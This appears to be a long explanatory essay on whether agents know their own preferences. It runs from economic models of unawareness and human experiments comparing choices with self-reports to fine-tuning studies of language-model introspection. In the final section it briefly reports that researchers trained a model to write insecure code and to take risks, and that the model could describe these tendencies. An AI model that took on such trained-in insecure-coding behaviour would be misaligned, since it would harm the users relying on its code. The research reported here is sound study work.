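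Hal's choices between phones he already knows would not reveal any of this. Piermont shows that any pattern of such choices that fits an unaware agent also fits a fully aware one. Piermont's method is to let Hal write any plan he likes, so the modeller never has to mention a phone Hal hasn't heard of. Hal also names the smallest payment for which he would commit to the plan. The modeller then draws a sum at random. If it is at least as large as Hal's figure, Hal receives the sum and the plan binds him; otherwise he gets nothing and chooses later. Hal's figure affects whether he commits but not how much he receives if he does, so he does best to name it honestly. If he would accept some plan for nothing, he will report that plan and a figure of zero.

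### Wanting something without being able to describe it

Awareness can also be partial. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) describe a shopper who has read that quantum computers factor integers faster than conventional ones, but has never heard of the qubit states that quantum computers use. In their terms, she is aware of the *concept* "quantum computer" without being aware of all the *properties* that define it. She can still know that quantum computers have some property that conventional ones lack, and want a computer with that property.

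Halpern and Piermont consider how far an agent's preferences can depend on things she is unaware of. Their most permissive assumption lets her utility depend on any property of an object, whether or not she is aware of it. An investor, for example, may prefer one stock to another without being able to say what is better about it, because other people are buying it and she supposes it has some merit she doesn't know about. A stricter assumption limits utility to the properties and concepts she is aware of. A shopper can then value a quantum computer as such, even if she knows of no property that distinguishes it from another computer. The strictest assumption counts only the properties she is aware of, so this shopper would value the two computers equally.

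The buyer's limited vocabulary restricts the contracts she can write. Suppose some quantum computers have the property she wants and others have a different one, but she can't articulate the difference, so she can't demand the right kind directly. If she learns that everything sold under a certain company's label is the wrong kind, she can still insist on the right to return any machine with that label. Halpern and Piermont prove that if the buyer and seller are aware of the same things, including concepts, and value only what they are aware of, they can always write a contract that both accept and that leaves no gains from trade unused.

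The shopper's self-report is incomplete but can still be true. She can truthfully say that she wants a quantum computer and that she can't explain exactly what makes it one.

### Unawareness of one's own preferences

The tenant in the flats example knows what noise is but hasn't noticed its own taste for it. This unawareness of a preference is a gap in the tenant's picture of itself. Schipper's test detects only gaps in an agent's picture of the world, such as unawareness of an event. It would not classify the tenant as unaware of anything, because noise does affect the tenant's choices.

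Schipper says his framework doesn't cover how agents reason about their own preferences, because its states describe only external facts. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) extends the test to states that also describe the agent's mind. Agents can then reason about their own preferences, but only at their present level of awareness or a lower one. For example, someone who ranks onions above all other food may never have considered that onions could cause a fatal disease. That person can't work out that they would give up onions on learning that an expert suspects this.

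Piermont comes closer, because he separates what an agent truly prefers from what it knows it prefers. Hal may truly prefer a phone he has never heard of. He may also prefer one familiar phone to another without knowing it, because he doesn't yet know the facts that decide the matter. But Piermont assumes that agents can act only on preferences they know they have, so Hal's unknown preferences never affect what he buys. This assumption rules out transparent preferences such as the tenant's taste for noise, which does affect which flat it takes. Halpern and Piermont do allow a property that the agent can't name to affect its choices, but their shopper knows what she is looking for and only lacks a word for it. The tenant doesn't know that it is looking for noise, even though it has the word.

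Cunningham and de Quidt's *Implicit Preferences* (2022) addresses the kind of problem the tenant has. In its example, a hiring manager chooses between men and women who each have either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman when two candidates have the same qualification and the man when their qualifications differ. No fixed ranking of the four candidates fits these choices, because they form a cycle. The woman with the PhD beats the man with the PhD, who beats the woman with the MBA, who beats the man with the MBA, who beats the woman with the PhD.

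Cunningham and de Quidt explain the circle with two layers of preference. The utility of candidate *x* when compared with candidate *z* is

$$u(x,z) = v(x) + \sum_i x_i\,\kappa_i\,\theta_i(x,z).$$

Here *v* is the candidate's explicit value. Each attribute *x<sub>i</sub>* is coded as 1 or −1, such as 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The direction of the implicit preference, *κ<sub>i</sub>*, is 1, 0 or −1, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of its influence in that comparison. The key assumption, called *dilution*, is that an implicit preference has more influence when the options also differ in other ways.

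Suppose, for example, that a woman's explicit value is 1 and a man's is 0, whatever their qualifications, and that the implicit preference favours men. The implicit preference has an influence of 0 when the candidates differ only in gender and 1 when their qualifications also differ. The woman is chosen over an equally qualified man because her utility is 1 and his is 0. If their qualifications differ, her utility falls to 0 and his rises to 1, so the man is chosen.

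"Implicit" describes a pattern of choice here, and it doesn't mean that the manager is unaware of the preference. Cunningham and de Quidt give three psychological accounts that produce the same pattern:

- The manager prefers men but follows a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman.
- The manager prefers men and doesn't want to look prejudiced. A choice between differently qualified candidates gives less away.
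- The manager has an unconscious good feeling about male candidates and sincerely thinks gender irrelevant. When gender is the only difference, the manager can identify the feeling and discount it. When qualifications differ too, the manager can't tell which part of the overall impression comes from gender.

A manager who follows the rule or worries about appearances could admit to preferring men, while one with the unconscious feeling would sincerely deny it. The evidence of implicit selfishness and implicit discrimination that Cunningham and de Quidt find in published data therefore does not show whether people knew of their own preferences.

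### Unreported, unnoticed or absent

The positive weight on noise in the flats example may likewise reflect a taste the tenant knows about but doesn't report, a taste the tenant hasn't noticed, or only the modeller's failure to record location. The choices and self-report could be the same in all three cases, so the modeller needs new observations to tell them apart.

The modeller can test whether noise has any influence by varying it independently of everything else, including location. If the tenant no longer favours the noisier flats, the weight on noise was an artefact. The modeller can test whether the tenant knows about a real influence by giving the tenant a reason to use that knowledge. For example, the tenant could write instructions in private for a friend who will choose the tenant's next flat, much as Hal has to instruct Avril.

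| Influence of noise | Choices when noise varies independently | Private instructions to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed but unreported | Favour noisier flats | Ask for a lively street |
| Unnoticed | Favour noisier flats | Ask for quiet |
| Only in the fitted model | Favour quieter flats, or show no effect | Ask for quiet, or don't mention noise |

The tenant's instructions are informative because it has to live with the result, but they aren't decisive. A tenant who disapproves of its own taste for noise might sincerely ask for quiet, as a dieter might ask a friend to hide the chips. Asking for a lively street shows that the tenant knows about its taste, but not that it has the privileged access that tests of introspection in language models are designed to detect.

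The verdict "unnoticed" is the hardest to establish because it depends on failing to find awareness. Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that observation can't distinguish unconscious influence from a split between what people can use in a decision and what they can report. A tenant who is dimly aware that noise affects her choice but can't put it into words would look the same as one who is unaware of it. Weak tests also make people look less aware than they are. According to Uhlmann's summary in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that better measures reveal more awareness of supposedly unconscious influences.

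### How asking changes the agent

A more specific question may detect awareness that a vague one missed, but it may also create that awareness. Schipper concedes that this applies to his own test. A householder who reads the small print closely enough to price the flood clause has now thought of floods. Schipper describes how this could show up in a series of choices. An agent picks policy A over B and then B over C, but reading C brings a new possibility to mind, and the agent then picks C over A. Offered A and B again, it now takes B. The cycle appears only once, and it shows that the agent was unaware of something but not what. A full test of the theory would also require the experimenter to make people unaware of things they had already thought of, which Schipper regards as practically impossible.

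Mentioning one new possibility can also change how an agent thinks about the rest. In another of Piermont's examples, Avril wants Hal to write a program over the summer. She knows of a language, Haskell, that might suit the job better than those he has heard of. If she mentions it, he may realise how much he doesn't know, expect to discover more good options on his own, and raise his price. In a numerical version of such a deal, the employer expects a payoff of 3 if she keeps quiet and 2.5 if she names the better option, even though that option would have left both better off at the worker's original price.

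Pairs of flats that differ only in noise may be a poor test of whether noise matters to the tenant. If Cunningham and de Quidt are right about dilution, an implicit preference has least influence in such pairs. The tenant sees that noise is the only difference, remembers that it wants quiet, and picks the quiet flat. A modeller who relied on these pairs could dismiss a real influence as an artefact. It is safer to vary noise at random across pairs that also differ in size, price and location, and to estimate its effect from all of them together.

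The order of the questions matters for the same reason. The modeller should record the choices first, then ask an open question about what the tenant was looking for, and only then ask about noise by name. If the tenant admits to liking noise only at the last step, it may have known all along or just found out. Further choices can help separate these possibilities, especially if the modeller compares them with the choices of similar tenants who never heard the question. A tenant who already knew should carry on as before, while one who has just found out may start choosing quieter flats, or may decide that it likes noise and see no reason to change.

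## Experiments comparing people's choices with their own accounts

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people since at least the 1970s. They vary something that might influence a choice, check whether it did, and then ask people to explain their choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described several such experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements.

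### Plausible reasons

In one of these experiments, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which the experimenters hoped would bring the brand name Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

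Those reasons may well have been true. About half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that other causes may often have mattered more than the word pair. The students' accounts were less accurate when the experimenters asked directly about the pairs. About a third said the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pair had probably influenced.

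Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they mostly share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. In another experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson's view would explain these answers, because position on a table, unlike knit or sheerness, isn't a sensible reason for liking stockings.

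If this is right, a stranger with the same theories should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague asked women to read a file on a job applicant and rate her on four qualities. The file varied in five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the details.

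| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers and the outsiders were equally right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades should count. On the other qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

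There are good reasons to doubt that these results show how well people usually know themselves. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. They also accept that a shopper might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The figures in the table are correlations between group averages, each over only five details. An outsider could match the average report without knowing which readers minded the spilled coffee most, so averages can hide the self-knowledge that the comparison was meant to find. Critics also faulted some of the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to how they had judged.

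In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) distinguish mental states, such as feeling happy or intending to go bowling, from the processes that lead from one state to another. Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people can observe these processes, and allowed that people know many of their own states. A tenant could therefore know that she finds a flat dreary without knowing that its quietness made her feel that way.

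Wilson later softened his claim that people have "little or no" access to their mental processes. In *Self-Knowledge*, a 2004 review, he and Elizabeth Dunn wrote that people "do not have full access to their mental processes" and discussed how people might come to know themselves better. He did not retract the earlier findings.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Group averages can't show that any particular person gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals doing so, using an effect they called choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this research as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had been widely cited but had not led to a research programme.

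In the first experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. Including swaps that came to light in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%.

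Some of the reasons could only have come from the swapped-in photograph, such as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues had raters score the explanations without knowing which ones followed a swap. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices.

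The experiment suggests that a fluent, confident reason is poor evidence that a self-report is grounded, because people gave equally fluent reasons for choices they had not made. But they may have known exactly what they liked about the first face when they chose it, and then lost track of which face it was.

People may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, give strong reasons to doubt that, at least for computer versions of the experiment. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick and showed them all the pairs again, they picked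 out about five in six of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't report. Many said they had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who had never objected, eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture on the screen.

When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces, people later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. That looks more like real blindness, but faces are hard to remember. People later recognised only about half of the face swaps they had objected to aloud, so the memory test must have missed some that they noticed silently. Grassi and colleagues concede that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where people might doubt their memory or hesitate to accuse the experimenter. *Self-Relevance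 Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* provides further evidence that people notice swaps without saying so. The detection rate among adolescents was about 10% at the time and over 50% when the experimenters asked afterwards. The original 13% is best read as the rate at which people spoke up.

### A hundred choices between homes

The most thorough comparison of choices and self-reports is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Without using deception, the researchers had people make a series of choices and then describe how they had made them. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices and compared it with that person's description. They analysed data from 1,144 participants across five studies, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

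Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, the options were real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot and dialogue, and at the end choosers had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. A table listed the attributes of both options, and choosers had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report on it.

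The logit model in the flats example assumes that people weigh every attribute and add up the results. Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts as well:

- Decide on a single attribute and ignore the rest.
- Consider several attributes but give them all the same weight.
- Note which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

A person can combine the last shortcut with either of the others, so there are six possible decision rules, including the full weighted sum. For each person, the computer estimated how probable each rule was, given the choices. This method favours simple rules automatically. A flexible rule could have produced many different sets of choices, so it gives a lower probability to any one of them. The fitted weight on attribute *i* is an average over the rules:

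$$\bar{w}_i = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{choices})\; w_i^{(m)}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub><sup>(m)</sup>* is the best weight on that attribute if the person used rule *m*. Suppose someone's choices make it 70% probable that she looked only at size, which gives size a weight of 1, and 30% probable that she used a weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on size. Her fitted weight on size is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Morris and colleagues tried the method on simulated choosers whose rules they knew. It correctly identified the shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

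After the choices, people read a plain description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. They also rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the attributes they had considered, and named the one that had mattered most. Morris and colleagues combined the three kinds of answer about attributes in the same way as the fitted weights. So if someone's choices suggested that she used a single attribute, the one she named counted for more than her detailed ratings. Using the choices in this way slightly favours agreement between them and the self-reports, although the results were similar under other ways of analysing the weights.

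| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of fitted and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported their whole decision rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations are high, and they don't depend much on the easy cases. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and anyone who could name it scored close to 1, but leaving these people out lowers the averages only slightly. A correlation can be high even when one weight has the wrong sign, as in the flats example, so Morris and colleagues also report the average distance between fitted and reported weights. With weights on a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films. Even 0.13 over nine attributes adds up to about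 1.2, so a person could still report a weight of −0.4 as 0.4 and get nearly everything else right.

People knew less about their decision rules. They got the whole rule right two to three times as often as the one in six expected from guessing, but more than half were still wrong about at least one shortcut. Some of these errors probably came from the fitted model, since it sometimes misidentified the shortcuts of simulated choosers too.

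The accuracy of people's reports ranged from worse than chance to almost perfect. Morris and colleagues gave participants a battery of tests and questionnaires, including one on how much insight people think they have into themselves, but none of the measures reliably predicted accuracy. A modeller therefore can't identify trustworthy self-reports by asking people how well they know themselves. The averages may also overstate how accurate people in general are, because the analysis left out 177 of the 900 choosers recruited, mostly for signs of inattention but in some cases for giving incoherent answers about which direction they preferred on an attribute.

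### Observers who saw the same choices

People might have inferred their weights by looking back over their choices, as anyone else could, so high accuracy alone doesn't establish privileged access. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each chooser with an observer, who saw all 100 choices and had to click on each option the chooser had picked. The observers then answered the same questions about the chooser and, unlike the choosers, were paid more for greater accuracy.

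The choosers' reported weights still had a higher average correlation with the fitted weights than the observers' did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also more likely to name the right decision rule. The results therefore pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, even though these observers were better informed than Nisbett and Wilson's, who had only brief descriptions.

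The choosers' advantage could still come from memory. Someone who has always turned down small flats can report that size matters to her without having observed anything about her last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues think memory is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. If choosers relied on theories shared by people like themselves, observers might have been more accurate about choosers who resembled them in traits such as age and sex, but they were not.

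Nisbett and Wilson had proposed a more direct check, which was to ask people for their weights *before* they see any cases. They had reviewed studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists reported their weights with some accuracy, and suggested that these experts were just reciting rules from their training. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. If people could have given the same weights in advance, their accuracy would show that they know their standing preferences and act on them, but would be weaker evidence that they can observe themselves choosing. This distinction would matter little to a modeller who only wants to know what someone prefers.

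Specialists underestimated how closely fitted and reported weights would match. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between the two sets of weights. Their mean guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior academics were the furthest off, with a mean guess of 0.32. However, the scientists' mean prediction for decision rules, 36% correct, was almost exactly right.

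### When the modeller's error looks like ignorance

The specialists may have been pessimistic because studies from the 1970s and 1980s fitted the wrong model to many people. Those studies assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants did. If a person uses a shortcut, a weighted sum can fit her choices but misdescribe how she made them, and her report then differs from the fitted model because the model is wrong.

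Suppose a tenant chooses between two flats by taking whichever is better on at least two of size, quiet and rent, ignoring by how much. The modeller offers her only pairs that differ by 5 square metres, 20 decibels and €500. On the scale used for the flats earlier, these are differences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. A weighted sum with weights of 10 on size, −2 on noise and −2 on price is always higher for the flat she takes, because each difference then adds or subtracts 1. She says, correctly, that all three attributes count equally for her. The modeller sees that size has five times the weight of each of the others and concludes that she is mistaken about her own preferences.

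A different pair would expose the mistake. If flat A is 30 square metres larger, 20 decibels louder and €500 more expensive, the weighted sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the model gives a 98% chance that she takes A. She takes B, which is better on two of the three attributes. A modeller could not have discovered this from good predictions on the original pairs, and so should test rival decision rules on pairs where the rules predict different choices before concluding that the self-report is wrong.

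It isn't clear how much of the earlier pessimism this explains. The older studies also used small samples, mostly of undergraduates, and the participants' choices had no consequences. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because any remaining errors in their models add noise and weaken the correlations. That is reasonable for random errors, but the choices also help participants with their self-reports, which strengthens the correlations.

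### Influences that were not on the list

Morris and colleagues showed participants a table of nine named attributes for the homes and films, then asked about those nine. In the stockings experiment, the influence was position, which people would not think to list. Morris and colleagues put the two options in random order to keep position from distorting the weights, and they excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the experiment did not test whether people notice the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers missed. Both results can be true, since people may know a good deal about how they weigh the attributes they are shown and still overlook the effect of an option's position.

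The instruction to pay attention also matters. Nisbett and Wilson said their experiments did not show that people could never be accurate, and mentioned alerting people to watch their own thinking as one way to test whether they could be. Morris and colleagues alerted their participants in this way. Someone viewing real flats gets no such instruction and sees no table, and Morris and colleagues accept that an attribute may be harder to notice when nobody has spelled it out.

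People's accuracy about how much they value a bigger kitchen is little evidence of how accurately they would report preferences they might be ashamed of. A hiring manager who favours men, for example, may not want to know it, or may know it and not want to say so. The experiments also provide little evidence about long-standing habits. Morris and colleagues point out that making 100 similar choices in a row might have pushed people towards habit, but a person who has bought the same coffee for ten years may no longer compare it with anything, and so may have no recent comparison to report.

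Morris and colleagues suggest introducing an influence that people couldn't guess, such as a subtle visual cue of a kind known to shift choices, and asking them how their way of choosing changed. A correct answer would be hard to explain by memory or general theories. Researchers can take this idea further with language models, because they can train a preference into the model and know in advance what an accurate report would be.

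## Language models trained to hold known preferences

When a person's report disagrees with the weights fitted to her choices, the modeller has nothing independent to check either against. With a language model, researchers can pick the weights, generate choices that follow them, and train the model further on those choices (*fine-tuning*). They can then compare both its later choices and its self-reports with the weights they picked. If they draw the weights at random, the model can't infer them from earlier training data about people's tastes.

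Plunkett and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes and films, was one of the researchers.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

The experiment used 100 fictional agents, each with a familiar name and one kind of decision to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then proceeded as follows:

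1. They generated 50 choices for each character, always picking the option with the higher weighted sum, and fine-tuned each model on all 5,000. The weights themselves never appeared in the examples.
2. They had each fine-tuned model make 50 new choices for each character, and used logistic regression to recover the fitted weights.
3. In separate conversations, they showed the model ten more pairs for each character. Instead of choosing, it had to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged the ten answers.
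4. They put the same questions about weights to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices.

They later gave the models some training in reporting as well. The table shows all the correlations.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and fitted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted and reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fitted and reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
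| Fitted and reported, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fitted and reported, for characters with no implanted preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The top row shows that the models learned the preferences and that the regression could recover them. The match isn't perfect, perhaps because the models kept some of their old assumptions about what people like. A model that still leaned towards large condos could then have guessed part of its own weights by common sense. Such guessing explains very little of the 0.54, however, because the original models' reports hardly correlate with the fitted weights.

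A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but a modeller who relied on these reports would still get the direction of perhaps one preference in three wrong. This estimate assumes that both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, in which case the reports would get the sign of a weight right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The target weights were spread more evenly than that, so the estimate is rough.

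### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues then tried to improve the reports. They fine-tuned the models again on the questions about weights for 50 of the characters, with the target weights as the correct answers, and tested them on the other 50. Then they swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to about 0.75, which under the same bell-curve assumption means the models would get the sign right about 77% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues compare this with the 0.80 for people choosing homes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the human study averaged a separate correlation for each person, while this study pooled the weights of all 100 characters.

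The gain also extended to 100 new characters for whom nobody had implanted preferences, so the models had to infer, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports about the old characters raised the correlations for the new ones from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7.

This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to ask a model about its existing preferences, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for implanted preferences, because the weights are no longer random. A model may use general knowledge both to choose a sensible cereal for Jean Valjean and to report sensible weights, and another model with the same knowledge might have given the same report. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to use the scale. The question asks "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute, so a model could take −100 to mean "hardly at all" when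 it should mean "strongly prefers less". Examples with correct answers would clear up that misunderstanding without teaching the model anything about its preferences.

### Tendencies that have a name

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from Jan Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking risk, and found that the models could describe those tendencies. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of Betley's experiments on models whose internals are public.

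In the simplest experiment, the training examples had the model prefer, for instance, a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Every answer fitted the training. In the second experiment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code described its code correctly at least 82% of the time. The third used a game in which the model had to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it itself. When the researchers asked indirectly about the word it wanted to hear, its answers fitted the training between 56% and 72% of the time.

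The model couldn't have copied its answer from the training examples, which showed the tendency without describing it, or from the questions, which contained no hint of which tendency the model had. But "risk or safety?" has only two possible answers, and both are everyday ideas that a model already has words for.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple way for a model's report of its own preferences to be accurate. They fine-tuned the model Gemma 3 12B to make either risky or safe choices. This had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The change pointed in much the same direction whether the model was reading about a gamble or about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the safe version, the words most closely associated with it included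 "cautious" and "lowering". A general push towards caution would make a model both choose a guaranteed payment and answer "safety" when asked what it prefers.

Such a report is grounded in a loose sense, because the same vector drives both the choice and the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets a stricter standard, which also requires some internal recognition of the state. In Lindsey's example, someone stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and when asked what it is thinking about, it says "I am thinking about love." The answer is correct, but the model may not have registered anything about its own state before it said the word.

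This explanation fits Plunkett and colleagues' random weights much less well. A single shift towards a familiar idea such as caution could make a model both act cautiously and describe itself as cautious, but it couldn't produce five unrelated weights for each of 100 characters.

### Models that predict their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, without implanting a preference. In a typical question, the model sees a prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and predicts the second letter of the answer it would give. In others, it predicts whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model must reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers check the prediction by giving it the prompt in a separate conversation.

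Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt that the training hadn't covered. They also trained other models on the same examples, to test whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could.

| Model whose answers are being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
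|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other does, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples. This comparison tests privileged access directly, which neither Betley's experiments nor Plunkett's did. It doesn't quite meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, under which the outside model should have all of the first model's training data. They had to assume that a large sample of the first model's behaviour was about as good.

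In a further experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts, but included no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that was only recalling what it had learned about itself earlier should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

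Binder and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about a long piece of writing, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge. The tasks at which the models succeeded have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know a model's answer can ask for it.

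### Simulating the choice

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. To predict the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then report the "u". This would explain the failures on long answers, because a model can't compose a whole film review internally before writing its first word.

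Self-simulation gives a model privileged access because an outsider can't run the same calculation from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that self-simulation doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues similarly object that predicting an output doesn't explain it. A tenant who imagines two flats and correctly says which she would take hasn't told us how much she minds noise.

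However, self-simulation could also account for much of Plunkett and colleagues' result. Their questions about weights came with a pair of options. Suppose a model works out which condo it would pick for Macbeth, then gives a positive weight to whatever that condo has more of and a negative weight to whatever it has less of. This is the plausible after-the-fact reasoning that Nisbett and Wilson described, and a single answer produced this way would be a poor estimate of the weights. But Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten answers about ten pairs. An attribute that matters a lot to Macbeth will usually favour the condo he gets, so its average weight stays large, while the effects of accidental differences between condos tend to cancel out.

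A rough calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose that the choices follow the weights exactly, that the differences between options are roughly bell-shaped, and that each answer is proportional to those differences. With *k* attributes and *n* pairs, the averaged answers correlate with the true weights at about

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{n\,a}{n\,a + 1 - a}}, \qquad a = \frac{2}{\pi k}.$$

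For five attributes, one answer gives a correlation of 0.36 and ten give 0.77. The correlation from ten answers is higher than the 0.54 GPT-4o reached without any training in reporting, and about the same as it reached after that training.

The calculation shows that self-simulation would be enough, but it doesn't show that the models used it. Researchers could check by asking for the weights without showing a pair of condos. They could also test whether the reported weights for Macbeth change from pair to pair, in favour of whichever condo the model would choose. A model reporting a stable set of weights should give nearly the same numbers each time.

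### A fact stored beside the preference

A model could also report its weights correctly without using the process that applies them. Training on Macbeth's choices might make a model choose low ceilings for Macbeth and, separately, store the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. If its report came from the stored fact, the model would go on reporting the preference even after losing it. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

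The researchers had already conceded that this was possible. Morris and Plunkett quote Betley and colleagues as saying that it was unclear whether the models were introspecting or whether choices and reports were "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett and colleagues likewise say they didn't test for introspection, and that fine-tuning the models to have certain weights may, as a side effect, have disposed them to report those weights. They called their second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" because the prompts asked the models to introspect, but they take no position on whether the models did.

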